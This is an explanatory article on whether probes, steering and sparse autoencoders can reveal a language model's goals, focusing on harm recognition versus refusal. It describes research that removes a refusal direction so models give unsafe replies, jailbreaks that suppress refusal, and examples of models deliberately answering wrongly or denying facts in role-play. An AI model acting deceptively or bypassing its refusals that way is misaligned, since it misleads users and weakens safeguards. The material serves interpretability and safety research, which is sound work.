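# Inferring behavioral dispositions from internal concept representations in language models

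## What it means to read a disposition from a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, computing many intermediate numbers, called activations, in the process. Researchers can often use these activations to identify properties of the text, such as whether a statement is true, a sentence describes envy, or a request is dangerous. Inferring a disposition means using the activations to predict what the model would do across a range of circumstances, including ones that have not come up yet. This is appealing because behavioral tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to set up.

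Inferring how a model will behave from its activations is hard because a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) examines harmful requests that three open chat models answered, and compares the activations at the end of each request with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. The activations were closer to the harmful average for 93.9% of these requests in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Models also sometimes refuse a harmless question because it contains a word like "strangle", even though their activations at the end of the question are closer to the harmless average.

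### Layers, positions and the chat template

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token. Llama-3-8B, for instance, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it:

h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + attention(l, t) + MLP(l, t)

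Here h(l, t) is the activation at layer l and token position t. The attention term brings in information from that token and the ones before it, and the MLP term (a small network inside the layer) transforms what is already at that position. An activation can therefore carry information about a whole request only from the request's last word onward. A claim like "the activations represent harm" needs to specify the layer and the position.

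In a chat model, software places the user's message inside a fixed template before the model processes it. One marker before the message opens the user's turn, and further markers after it close the turn and open the reply. The model therefore continues computing at a few token positions between the last word of the request and the first word of the answer. Zhao and colleagues took their harmfulness direction from the end of the request and their refusal direction from the end of the template, for reasons covered with the intervention experiments.

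### The tools

The simplest way to recover a concept is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for labeled examples of the concept and low for the rest, usually with 0.5 as the cutoff. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built a probe of this kind for ambition. They had a language model write 11,854 short examples in pairs of similar form. In one pair, a man announces that he wants a million followers, and a woman wants her followers to see a post. They then trained probes on the activations of Llama-3-8B and applied one to longer stories, word by word. Its output rose above 0.5 when a sentence implied ambition and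 fell again when the story moved on.

The ambition belongs to a character in the text, so nobody would conclude that Llama-3-8B is ambitious. But the same inference seems natural when the concept is "deception" or "harm".

A second method needs no training. The researcher averages the activations for examples with the concept, averages those for examples without it, and subtracts:

v = mean(h, concept present) − mean(h, concept absent)

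The difference in means, v, is a direction in activation space. We can score a new activation by how far it lies along v, or by which of the two averages it is closer to in angle, as Zhao and colleagues did.

Either kind of direction can also serve as a lever. In steering, the researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model runs and lets the later layers carry on from the altered values:

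h′ = h + a · v

The number *a* sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. Steering causes any difference between the steered output and the ordinary one.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions in a model's activations without researchers choosing the concepts beforehand. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large set, with most of the weights at zero. Researchers call these directions features and try to label them afterward by looking at the text on which each one is active. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE with 16,384 features on Google's Gemma-2-9B. The reconstructed activations were close to the originals but not identical (an average cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means the same direction), so a study of features always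 leaves out part of the activation. Abdelwahab and colleagues also complain that researchers cannot make the training produce a feature for a particular concept.

### Four claims

People who say that a model "represents" harm may mean any of four things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

| Claim | In the case of harm | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | A separate classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations | Accuracy on examples the classifier never saw, against classifiers trained on random labels |
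| The model causally uses it | Altering the representation changes the output in the way that "this is harmful" predicts | Steering, removal or swapping, against random changes of the same size |
| It governs behavior across many situations | The same representation shapes replies in other wordings, other tasks, tool use and under attack | Predictions fixed in advance for situations unlike those that supplied the direction, with the interventions repeated there |
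| It is a goal or value of the model | The model works toward less harm by whatever means the situation offers | Blocking one route to see whether the model takes another; altering the state to see whether the outcome it works toward shifts |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw the first of these distinctions using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Questions on the lowest rung are about whether two things go together, those on the next are about whether changing one changes the other, and those on the highest are about what would have happened in a particular case if one of them had been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not answer a question on a higher one. Their worked example is refusal. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer,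 but on their account this does not even establish that the layer computes refusal. If altering those activations changes how often the model refuses, then the alteration has that effect under the conditions tested, but this does not show that anyone has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's refusals).

Joshi and colleagues discount SAE labels in the same way. A label that predicts when a feature becomes active is evidence of association, and they point out that automatic scores for such labels can be high even on random structure.

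The ladder is less help with dispositions. Its top rung concerns whether one jailbroken reply would have been a refusal if the activations had been different. That is hard to establish, but a disposition also covers prompts that nobody has written yet, so inferring one requires some reason to think that results from the tested cases will carry over to new ones. Joshi and colleagues list cases where they did not, such as a circuit whose removal suppressed a behavior on the test set but which proved brittle once the inputs changed. The last row of the table requires more than generalization, because a state could govern refusals in every setting anyone tries and still be closer to a reflex than to an aim. Distinguishing the two requires some theory of what beliefs and desires are.

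### Why an accurate probe does not show use

The gap between decoding and use was a familiar worry well before chat models. In 2019 it took the form of a suspicion about the probe itself: given enough flexibility and enough examples, a classifier can learn a task on its own, with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of the time. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again. Only memorization can succeed on the random version. They named the difference selectivity:

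selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second does nearly as well on random tags. This is a large part of why people now prefer linear probes.

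*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize. Computing a difference in means involves no training in which memorization could occur, so it needs other checks. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares such directions with shuffled labels and with random directions.

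These controls help establish only that a concept is decodable, not that the model uses it. Even a perfectly selective probe may pick up information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

The obvious remedy is to take the information out and see what breaks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early model that predicts words from their context. To remove a probe's direction w from an activation, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

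h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

One round of removal is seldom enough, because a newly trained probe will often find the property along another direction. So they repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

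A probe identified where phrases begin with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for a constant guess. Removing this information did not hurt word prediction, whose accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe identified with 89.5% accuracy, cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. That removal took out 585 directions, and removing 585 random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%, so the loss of part-of-speech information may not explain the whole drop. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much removal hurt word prediction, although six is a small number from which to conclude that no relation exists.

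The null result for phrase beginnings is weaker than it looks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that unchanged output does not prove that a model isn't using the removed information, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer another way. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT had used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by about a point and a half, compared with less than half a point for removing random directions. Positive results are also hard to interpret, because removing the target information can remove related information too. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses for causal experiments, and advise against using probing results to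 evaluate a model's safety, among other things.

Work on newer models shows that the direction that best decodes a property can be useless for changing the model's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes for the birth years of 8,000 people on Llama-2-7B. For each test they took two people, replaced the first person's value along the probe's direction with the second person's, and checked whether the decade the model predicted moved toward the second person's. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the birth years less accurately, with an error of 0.25 against 0.07, but the error after swapping along its direction was only 7.1.

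The explanation is a piece of algebra. Along any one principal direction of variation in the activations, the fitted weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero and the activations hardly vary along a direction, the divisor is tiny, and a trace of accidental covariance becomes an enormous weight. The probe then leans on directions that the model barely uses. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by looking at the intervention results, so the figure of 7.1 shows what a penalty can achieve and is no independent test of the penalized probe. The failure of the unpenalized one does not depend on that choice.

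Tiwari and colleagues found a similar split inside a single probe. They trained hold on a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer falsely, and ranked the SAE features by their alignment with the probe and by how much they affected the model's True-or-False answer. The top 16 features on each list had two in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, so the evidence for the ordering is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports the same pattern in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, where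 the features that produce a probe's score are largely different from those that drive the generated text.

The old warning that decodability does not imply reliance also applies over the course of training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) repeat it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, where they followed two Pythia models through 143,000 training steps. The models' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies very early, by step 256 in one model and step 128 in the other, and then moved away, as expected of models learning to use context. Yet probes went on recovering word frequency from the activations about as well as before. A probe's score can therefore stay steady while what the model does changes a lot, although these models may still use frequency as one ingredient among many. Wang and colleagues also propose measuring how strongly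 the training loss responds to changes along a concept's directions, but they caution that this isn't evidence that the model uses the concept either.

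## Conceptual arguments about when an internal state counts as a goal

A model can use a representation that isn't one of its goals. A thermostat uses its reading of the room's temperature, but the part that most resembles a goal, if any does, is the target temperature set on the dial. Philosophers distinguish a state's content (what it is about) from its role (what it makes the system do). Whether a state is a goal depends on its role, so the evidence probes give about its content is not enough to show that it is a goal.

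### Content and role in two small models

Imagine two models that each compute a number, a, which is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Each model also computes a refusal logit, a score that the sigmoid function converts into the probability of refusing. In Model A the logit is 4a − 2. In Model B it is 4b − 2, where b is some other number that happens to be 0 for the request at hand. When a harmful request arrives, a is 1 in both models:

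Model A: sigmoid(4 × 1 − 2) = sigmoid(2) = 0.88

Model B: sigmoid(4 × 0 − 2) = sigmoid(−2) = 0.12

A probe on a reads both models perfectly, so it cannot tell them apart. Setting a to 0 can.

| | Reading of the probe | Probability of refusal | Probability after setting a to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | harmful | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Model B | harmful | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Suppose that b is 1 whenever the request contains an alarming word such as "strangle". Model B then has a 0.88 probability of refusing a harmless request that contains such a word, even though a is 0. If every harmful request in a test contained an alarming word and no harmless request did, the two models would refuse at the same rates, and we could not tell them apart from their replies or the probe.

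In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) discuss Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. Probes on its activations recovered whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of only 1.7%. But the activations might have preserved only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and computed the board from those moves. Editing the activations can test this. In their simplified version, one coordinate is 1 if a given square is black, 0 if it is blank and −1 if it is white. If changing that coordinate changes the model's next move as the altered board would predict, they count this as strong evidence that the model itself tracks the board.

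A representation that passes that test is still only a candidate for a belief. Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. If there is a mismatch with the world, a belief is supposed to change to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to change to fit a desire. If a is 1 for a harmless request, the error is in a, so a is belief-like at best.

In Model A, moreover, the same number both describes the request and triggers the refusal. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations, and an animal's warning call may be one, since it signals a predator and prompts flight at once. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, excludes them. On his definition, belief and desire must be separable, so that the same belief combined with a different desire leads to different behavior, and the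 same desire combined with a different belief does too. Model A would meet this condition if it had a second number, d:

refusal logit = d(4a − 2)

With d at 1 the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and with d at −1 it does the reverse. The candidate goal is d, and a probe on a gives no information about it. If d is always 1, the formula is the same as Model A's, so a model with a fixed goal and a model with a reflex give the same replies, and edits to a have the same effects in both. Finding and changing d would distinguish them. Thormann's condition is easy to meet, and he accepts that a thermostat meets it, though a thermostat can "believe" or "desire" only temperatures.

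### What three theories require of a desire

Dispositionalists hold that to have a belief or desire is to be disposed to act in certain ways across actual and possible circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) takes its main formulation of this view from Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, a system desires an outcome if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce that outcome if its beliefs were correct. It believes a claim if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to get it what it wants if that claim and its other beliefs were correct.

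On this account, an activation pattern matters only if it causes the right dispositions or is evidence of them. A model with a desire to prevent harm would have to do more than refuse requests. Depending on the situation, it might warn somebody, choose a safer tool or ask what the request is for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example is an agent in Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are programs that use a language model to make plans. The agent's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every other resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. That one goal explains many conversations that would otherwise have little in common.

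Some dispositionalists think that having a belief or desire also requires being disposed to have certain conscious experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel, for instance, would count a system with only the behavioral and cognitive dispositions as a borderline believer. If this view is right, no experiment on refusals could fully establish that a model has a desire.

Taking Daniel Dennett's intentional stance toward a system means treating it as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from the beliefs and desires attributed to it. If this predicts its behavior well, Dennett holds that the system really has those beliefs and desires. He adds that the attribution must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would, so that thermometers don't count as having beliefs. Model A does not meet this condition, because the formula 4a − 2 already predicts every reply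 and saying that it wants to prevent harm adds nothing.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt Dennett's approach. They point out that, under this approach, an explicit internal representation is perhaps sufficient for a belief but not necessary. If the same holds for desires, then failing to find a goal in a model's activations does not show that the model has none.

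Representationalists, including Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a desire must be an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. Fodor set three conditions for a psychological theory to count as one about beliefs and desires. First, the states it describes must have contents that one can evaluate, as one evaluates a belief for truth. Second, the states must have causal powers. Third, the generalizations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. One such generalization is that someone who wants a drink and believes there is one in the kitchen will tend to go there. Dretske's work adds that a state can represent something only if the system carries information about that thing, which is close to what a probe measures.

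Fodor's theory is the most favorable to people who study activations. Goldstein and Levinstein expect it to be easier to apply than Dennett's because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. But a harm representation that passes both the probing and editing tests has met only Fodor's first two conditions, and not the third, which concerns how the state combines with others.

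*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) explains why carrying information is not enough for belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, and a dictionary carries information about the world, but neither the snow nor the dictionary knows anything. Representing something is not enough either. A person can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant, and the imagining is not faulty for being false, as a belief would be.

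They then apply this standard to language models. Training on text alone selects internal states for how well they help predict the next token, so a state can be false and still fulfill its function. On this argument, such states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the states the additional function of being true, and then they can become beliefs. Something similar presumably applies to representations of harm. A model trained only on text may represent harm because dangerous and innocent requests tend to have different continuations, which is no reason to call the representation an aim.

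### When behavior changes with the prompt

On all three theories, it is harder to attribute desires to a model if a small change in wording greatly changes its behavior. A disposition to bring about an outcome has to hold across circumstances, an interpreter needs a pattern to interpret, and an internal state that guides behavior under one phrasing but not another hardly plays the role of a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this sensitivity to wording potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two replies.

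One view is that each conversation creates a separate agent. On this view, a model playing chess has the goal of winning but no goal related to the poetry it wrote the day before. This may be right, but it would make inferring dispositions much less useful. If goals last only as long as a conversation, a developer who finds one in a model's activations learns little about how the model will behave in the next user's conversation.

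The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied output, and that the model sometimes says what it does not believe. The model's behavior would then still be predictable across conversations. But pleasing the user is such a flexible goal that it can explain almost any output after the fact, so the claim needs to be tested with predictions made in advance.

The preprint *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) proposes a standard that such predictions could test. A value-like disposition should influence perception, planning and action when surface details vary, persist when nobody is there to approve, and fit with the model's other commitments. The preprint cites an experiment by Kovač and colleagues in which the ranking of language models' expressed values became less stable as conversations grew longer. This counts against treating those expressed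 values as settled, though the values a model expresses could differ from those that guide its actions.

However, a model's behavior can vary even when its goal is stable. For example, a model with the formula d(4a − 2) and d fixed at 1 answers some requests and refuses others because a changes. For the goal to be stable, the behavior must promote the same outcome, given what the model takes the situation to be. Judging whether a goal is stable therefore also requires knowing the model's beliefs.

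### Many beliefs and goals fit one action

The same formula shows why that is difficult. Suppose the model answers a harmful request. It may have misread the request as harmless while aiming to prevent harm (a = 0, d = 1), or it may have recognized the harm and aimed to cause it (a = 1, d = −1). In both cases, the refusal logit is −2 and the probability of answering is 0.88.

Smith and colleagues develop this into a general argument. They call beliefs, desires and actions the intentional triad, and note that knowing two of them often lets us predict the third. People who study animals can reasonably guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. We have no comparable list of drives for a language model, and its beliefs are uncertain too. Only its actions are known, and many pairs of beliefs and desires predict the same actions.

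One of their examples involves harm directly. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, announces that the correct answer will allow them to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A wrong letter looks like an attempt to trick the user. But Google's Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a letter and then went on to explain that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that two tendencies, to refuse and to obey the instruction about format, produced a wrong answer as a compromise. They also allow that the model "wanted" to deceive but could not suppress its habit of adding disclaimers. (The same ambiguity makes it hard to label examples of deception for training a probe.)

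A model's beliefs are uncertain partly because a prompt can change them. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false statements were not lies. A researcher who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini would infer an intention to mislead that may not have existed.

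They leave room for attributing goals. Some indeterminacy is harmless, as when a man says he left his keycard at home and there is no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. For other cases, they recommend changing the situation. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way at an owner who is plainly skeptical, the simpler explanation gains support. The equivalent test for a language model is to vary what it has reason to believe and see whether its actions change accordingly. They also suggest studying models that act, because a model that only converses can contradict itself but takes no other actions to compare with what it says.

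Reading beliefs from activations could fill in part of the triad. If a is the model's belief about harm and its value is 1, then the model did not misread the request. But Stalnaker defines belief by the desires it serves and desire by the beliefs it relies on, so showing that a is a belief, rather than information the model does not use, already requires assumptions about what the model is trying to do. Researchers can reduce this circularity by testing many combinations of situation and goal together, but not by taking a single reading.

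### Goals may have no matching circuit

"The model wants to prevent harm" describes a system in terms of beliefs and desires, while "this layer adds that vector" describes a step in a computation. A more basic worry about looking for goals in activations is that an item in one description may not correspond to a single item in the other. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor to a university who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor mistakenly expects one more building, when the university is the way the buildings he has already seen are organized. Looking for the part of a network that contains its goal could be the same mistake.

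Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. This tendency is real, and an opponent can learn to predict it, but the program need not contain any feature that represents discovered attacks, because each one can emerge separately from the search. They don't think language models work in quite this way, and use the example only to show that such systems can exist.

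The correspondence between goals and internal representations could also be partial. Several mechanisms might carry out what looks like one goal, or one goal might consist of simpler states that do have recognizable representations. Refusal seems to be one of the simpler cases, because researchers have found a direction in activation space that reliably produces it. This finding is a reason to look for similar directions, but it doesn't show that every state of interest has one.

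A practical reply is that safety work can proceed without settling any of this, because catching deception may only require detecting that a model believes one thing and says another, whatever its ultimate goals are. Smith and colleagues take this proposal seriously because knowingly false statements are much easier to elicit than strategic deception, but they object that it still depends on identifying beliefs, which raises the same problems of role-play and shifting context. The method would also miss a model that says whatever will please the user without representing whether it is true. And a model could have a simple representation of "Paris is in France" but not of "this safeguard is adequate".

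For harm, the corresponding method is to flag any response in which the model complied even though its activations indicated a harmful request. Researchers can build this without a theory of goals, but how well it works depends on the model. Based on the figures of Zhao and colleagues, it would have caught nearly all of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered, but little more than half of those that Qwen2 answered. A flagged response also leaves open why the model complied.

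### Is recognizing harm a moral judgment?

If recognizing harm amounted to judging that something is wrong, it might seem to involve having a goal. Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgments have to motivate. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motivation against doing it. On their view, someone who calls an act wrong but has no such motivation is only reporting what other people call wrong. Externalists think a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and not care.

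In Model B, a has no effect on refusal. If it has no effect on anything else either, an internalist will deny that it is a moral judgment, because internalists hold that moral judgments motivate. An externalist can accept that it is one, but must then look elsewhere for any motive. So neither view lets a researcher infer a goal from a probe's reading alone.

Nor does compliance prove that motivation is absent, because most internalists allow other motives to outweigh a moral one. Suppose a jailbreak subtracts 5 from Model A's refusal logit:

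With a = 1: sigmoid(4 − 2 − 5) = sigmoid(−3) = 0.047

With a = 0: sigmoid(0 − 2 − 5) = sigmoid(−7) = 0.0009

Model A now answers about 95% of harmful requests, even though its harm representation still makes refusal about 50 times more likely than it would otherwise be. Someone who saw only the replies would have trouble distinguishing this model from one in which harm recognition had no effect. A chat model that represents a request as harmful and answers it anyway could be either kind.

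It is also doubtful that "harmful" is a moral concept here. A toxicologist can recognize a poison without making a moral judgment. Likewise, a model may represent that a request concerns something dangerous, or that its developers want the request refused, without representing that answering would be wrong. The internalist's claim applies only to judgments of wrongness, so it does not cover these other representations.

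Behavior can also occur without anything we would call valuing. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off, though he had no interest in hearing anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini connect the case to Chris Heathwood's distinction between being merely disposed to pursue something and being genuinely attracted to it, which Heathwood uses to explain which desires make a life go better. They consider the suggestion that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action only if it chose the action by reasoning toward its basic goals, which would exclude compulsions and rote habits. By that standard, a model's refusal triggered by an alarming word would resemble Quinn's turning on radios, even if it happened every time.

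Zare takes a similar distinction from Aristotle. A continent person does the right thing despite wanting to do otherwise, while a virtuous person's feelings agree with their reason. The two can act identically in ordinary circumstances but may act differently when circumstances change, so Zare considers approved outputs poor evidence of alignment.

### Whose state does the model represent?

A state can have the content of a desire, and affect the output, without being the model's desire. Zare warns that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character, a user or the persona it is presenting. Abdelwahab and colleagues tracked ambition through stories, but the ambition belonged to the characters, and the model needed to represent it to continue the text sensibly. Changing such a representation would change the continuation, so evidence that the model uses a state does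 not show whether the desire is the model's own.

Role-play makes it harder to attribute a goal to a model, because the character's words are also the model's output. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. It denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. An actor who speaks false lines is not trying to fool the audience. Similarly, the character may intend to deceive even if the model does not, and Smith and colleagues regard the question as open. When they told the model it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

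In Smallville, a single language model, GPT-3.5, did the planning for residents with different goals, and each resident's goals were stored in a text file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute one resident's desire for a party to the whole agent, which consists of the model, its files and the program that connects them. The model helped to pursue that desire, but it would also have helped to pursue another resident's. Activations recorded while it planned the party might well represent the party as something wanted. They would predict what that agent did next, but would poorly predict what the same model would do with a different file.

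Zare describes research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, that found separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion in a conversation. But the directions for the current speaker overlapped with directions taken from stories about third parties, so a direction that responds to "fear" may not reveal who is afraid. The harmfulness direction has the same ambiguity. A high reading at the end of a request could mean that the user intends harm, that people would generally call the request harmful, or that the assistant objects to it. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to keep the dangerous content the same and vary whose intention or objection is involved, for example by having a novelist, a poisoner and a worried parent ask about the same poison.

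## Intervention experiments on harm recognition and refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so they refuse most of them. This makes it hard to tell whether a pattern in a model's activations represents the harmfulness of the request or the coming refusal. Since 2024, researchers have tried to separate the two by altering one pattern at a time and observing how the model's replies change.

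### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every template position after the instruction. Each difference gave a candidate direction. They tested the candidates on 64 further instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, with little other effect on the model.

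Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and position, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe replies. When they added the direction at a single layer, the models refused harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

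That reply could mean that the steering led the model to represent yoga as dangerous, and so to refuse. The steering could also have triggered the refusal directly, with the model then giving the kind of reason that usually accompanies one. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Their method could not distinguish these possibilities because it subtracted the model's average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. The model generally refuses the harmful instructions and accepts the harmless ones, so the difference could reflect either harm or refusal.

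Many later papers nevertheless assumed that the direction encoded harm. Zhao and colleagues cite several, including one that interpreted removing the direction as causing the model to represent requests as harmless.

Refusal also involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions in 2025 that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these kinds differ, but steering along any of them leads to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), removing the SAE features aligned with one category's direction in Gemma-2-9B lowered refusal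 selectively in that category. The direction from 2024 is therefore better regarded as one effective way to control refusal than as the whole mechanism.

### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues studied cases where harm and refusal do not coincide, using three chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Qwen2 (7 billion). With the full chat template, the models refused between 96% and 100% of a set of harmful requests. Without the template markers that follow the request, the rate fell to 85.3% for Llama 2, 81.3% for Qwen2 and 58.9% for Llama 3. The last token of a request already has access to everything before it, so part of the refusal seemed to form only afterward, while the model was processing the markers. So they compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

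At each position and layer, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it had accepted. They then scored other requests by which average they were closer to:

s = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless)

For example, if a request's activation has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the first average and 0.62 with the second, s is 0.08 and the request falls on the "refused harmful" side. This score cannot distinguish harm from refusal for an ordinary request, because the two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Scores for the exceptions can separate the two, and on average the exceptions fell as follows.

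| Request | At the end of the request | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request were grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template were grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. All three models showed this pattern, though in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison at neighboring tokens, the last token of the request was the only one where both harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused were grouped by harm in every model. The score at the end of the request, averaged over all layers, can be called the model's harm reading,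 and the matching score at the end of the template its refusal reading.

The choice of data may explain part of the result. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions with alarming words. Other XSTest questions were included in the average for accepted harmless requests, while most of the refused harmful requests came from collections that consist largely of commands. The refused XSTest questions may therefore have been close to the harmless average partly because their phrasing was similar. But phrasing cannot explain why the same questions moved to the other side at the end of the template.

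### Steering along each direction

These comparisons show only that harm and refusal can be decoded at different positions. To test whether the models use the harm representation, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the end of the request. They then added this direction to the activations of harmless requests, one layer at a time. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these requests, with the largest effect at layer 9. When they added the refusal direction instead, it refused up to 100%, with the largest effect at layer 11.

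In Llama 3, then, the harm representation affects behavior, unlike the number *a* in Model B. Moving a harmless request's activations toward those of harmful requests almost guarantees a refusal. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, however, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models decide whether to refuse partly from the harm signal, but that this signal is sometimes insufficient.

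The accuracy of the harm reading would have predicted this difference poorly. Among the harmful requests that each model answered, the reading was correct far more often for Llama 2 than for Llama 3, yet the harmfulness direction had much more effect on Llama 3's refusals. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but harmfulness in Llama 2 is another example of a concept that is easy to decode but has weak influence on behavior.

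The harmfulness direction might still be only the refusal direction mixed with other components. In Llama 2 the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. This is low compared with the activations of refused requests, whose average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.57, while the average for accepted requests was −0.14. But 0.1 is more than chance would usually produce, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A large enough push along one direction might therefore have some of the other's effect.

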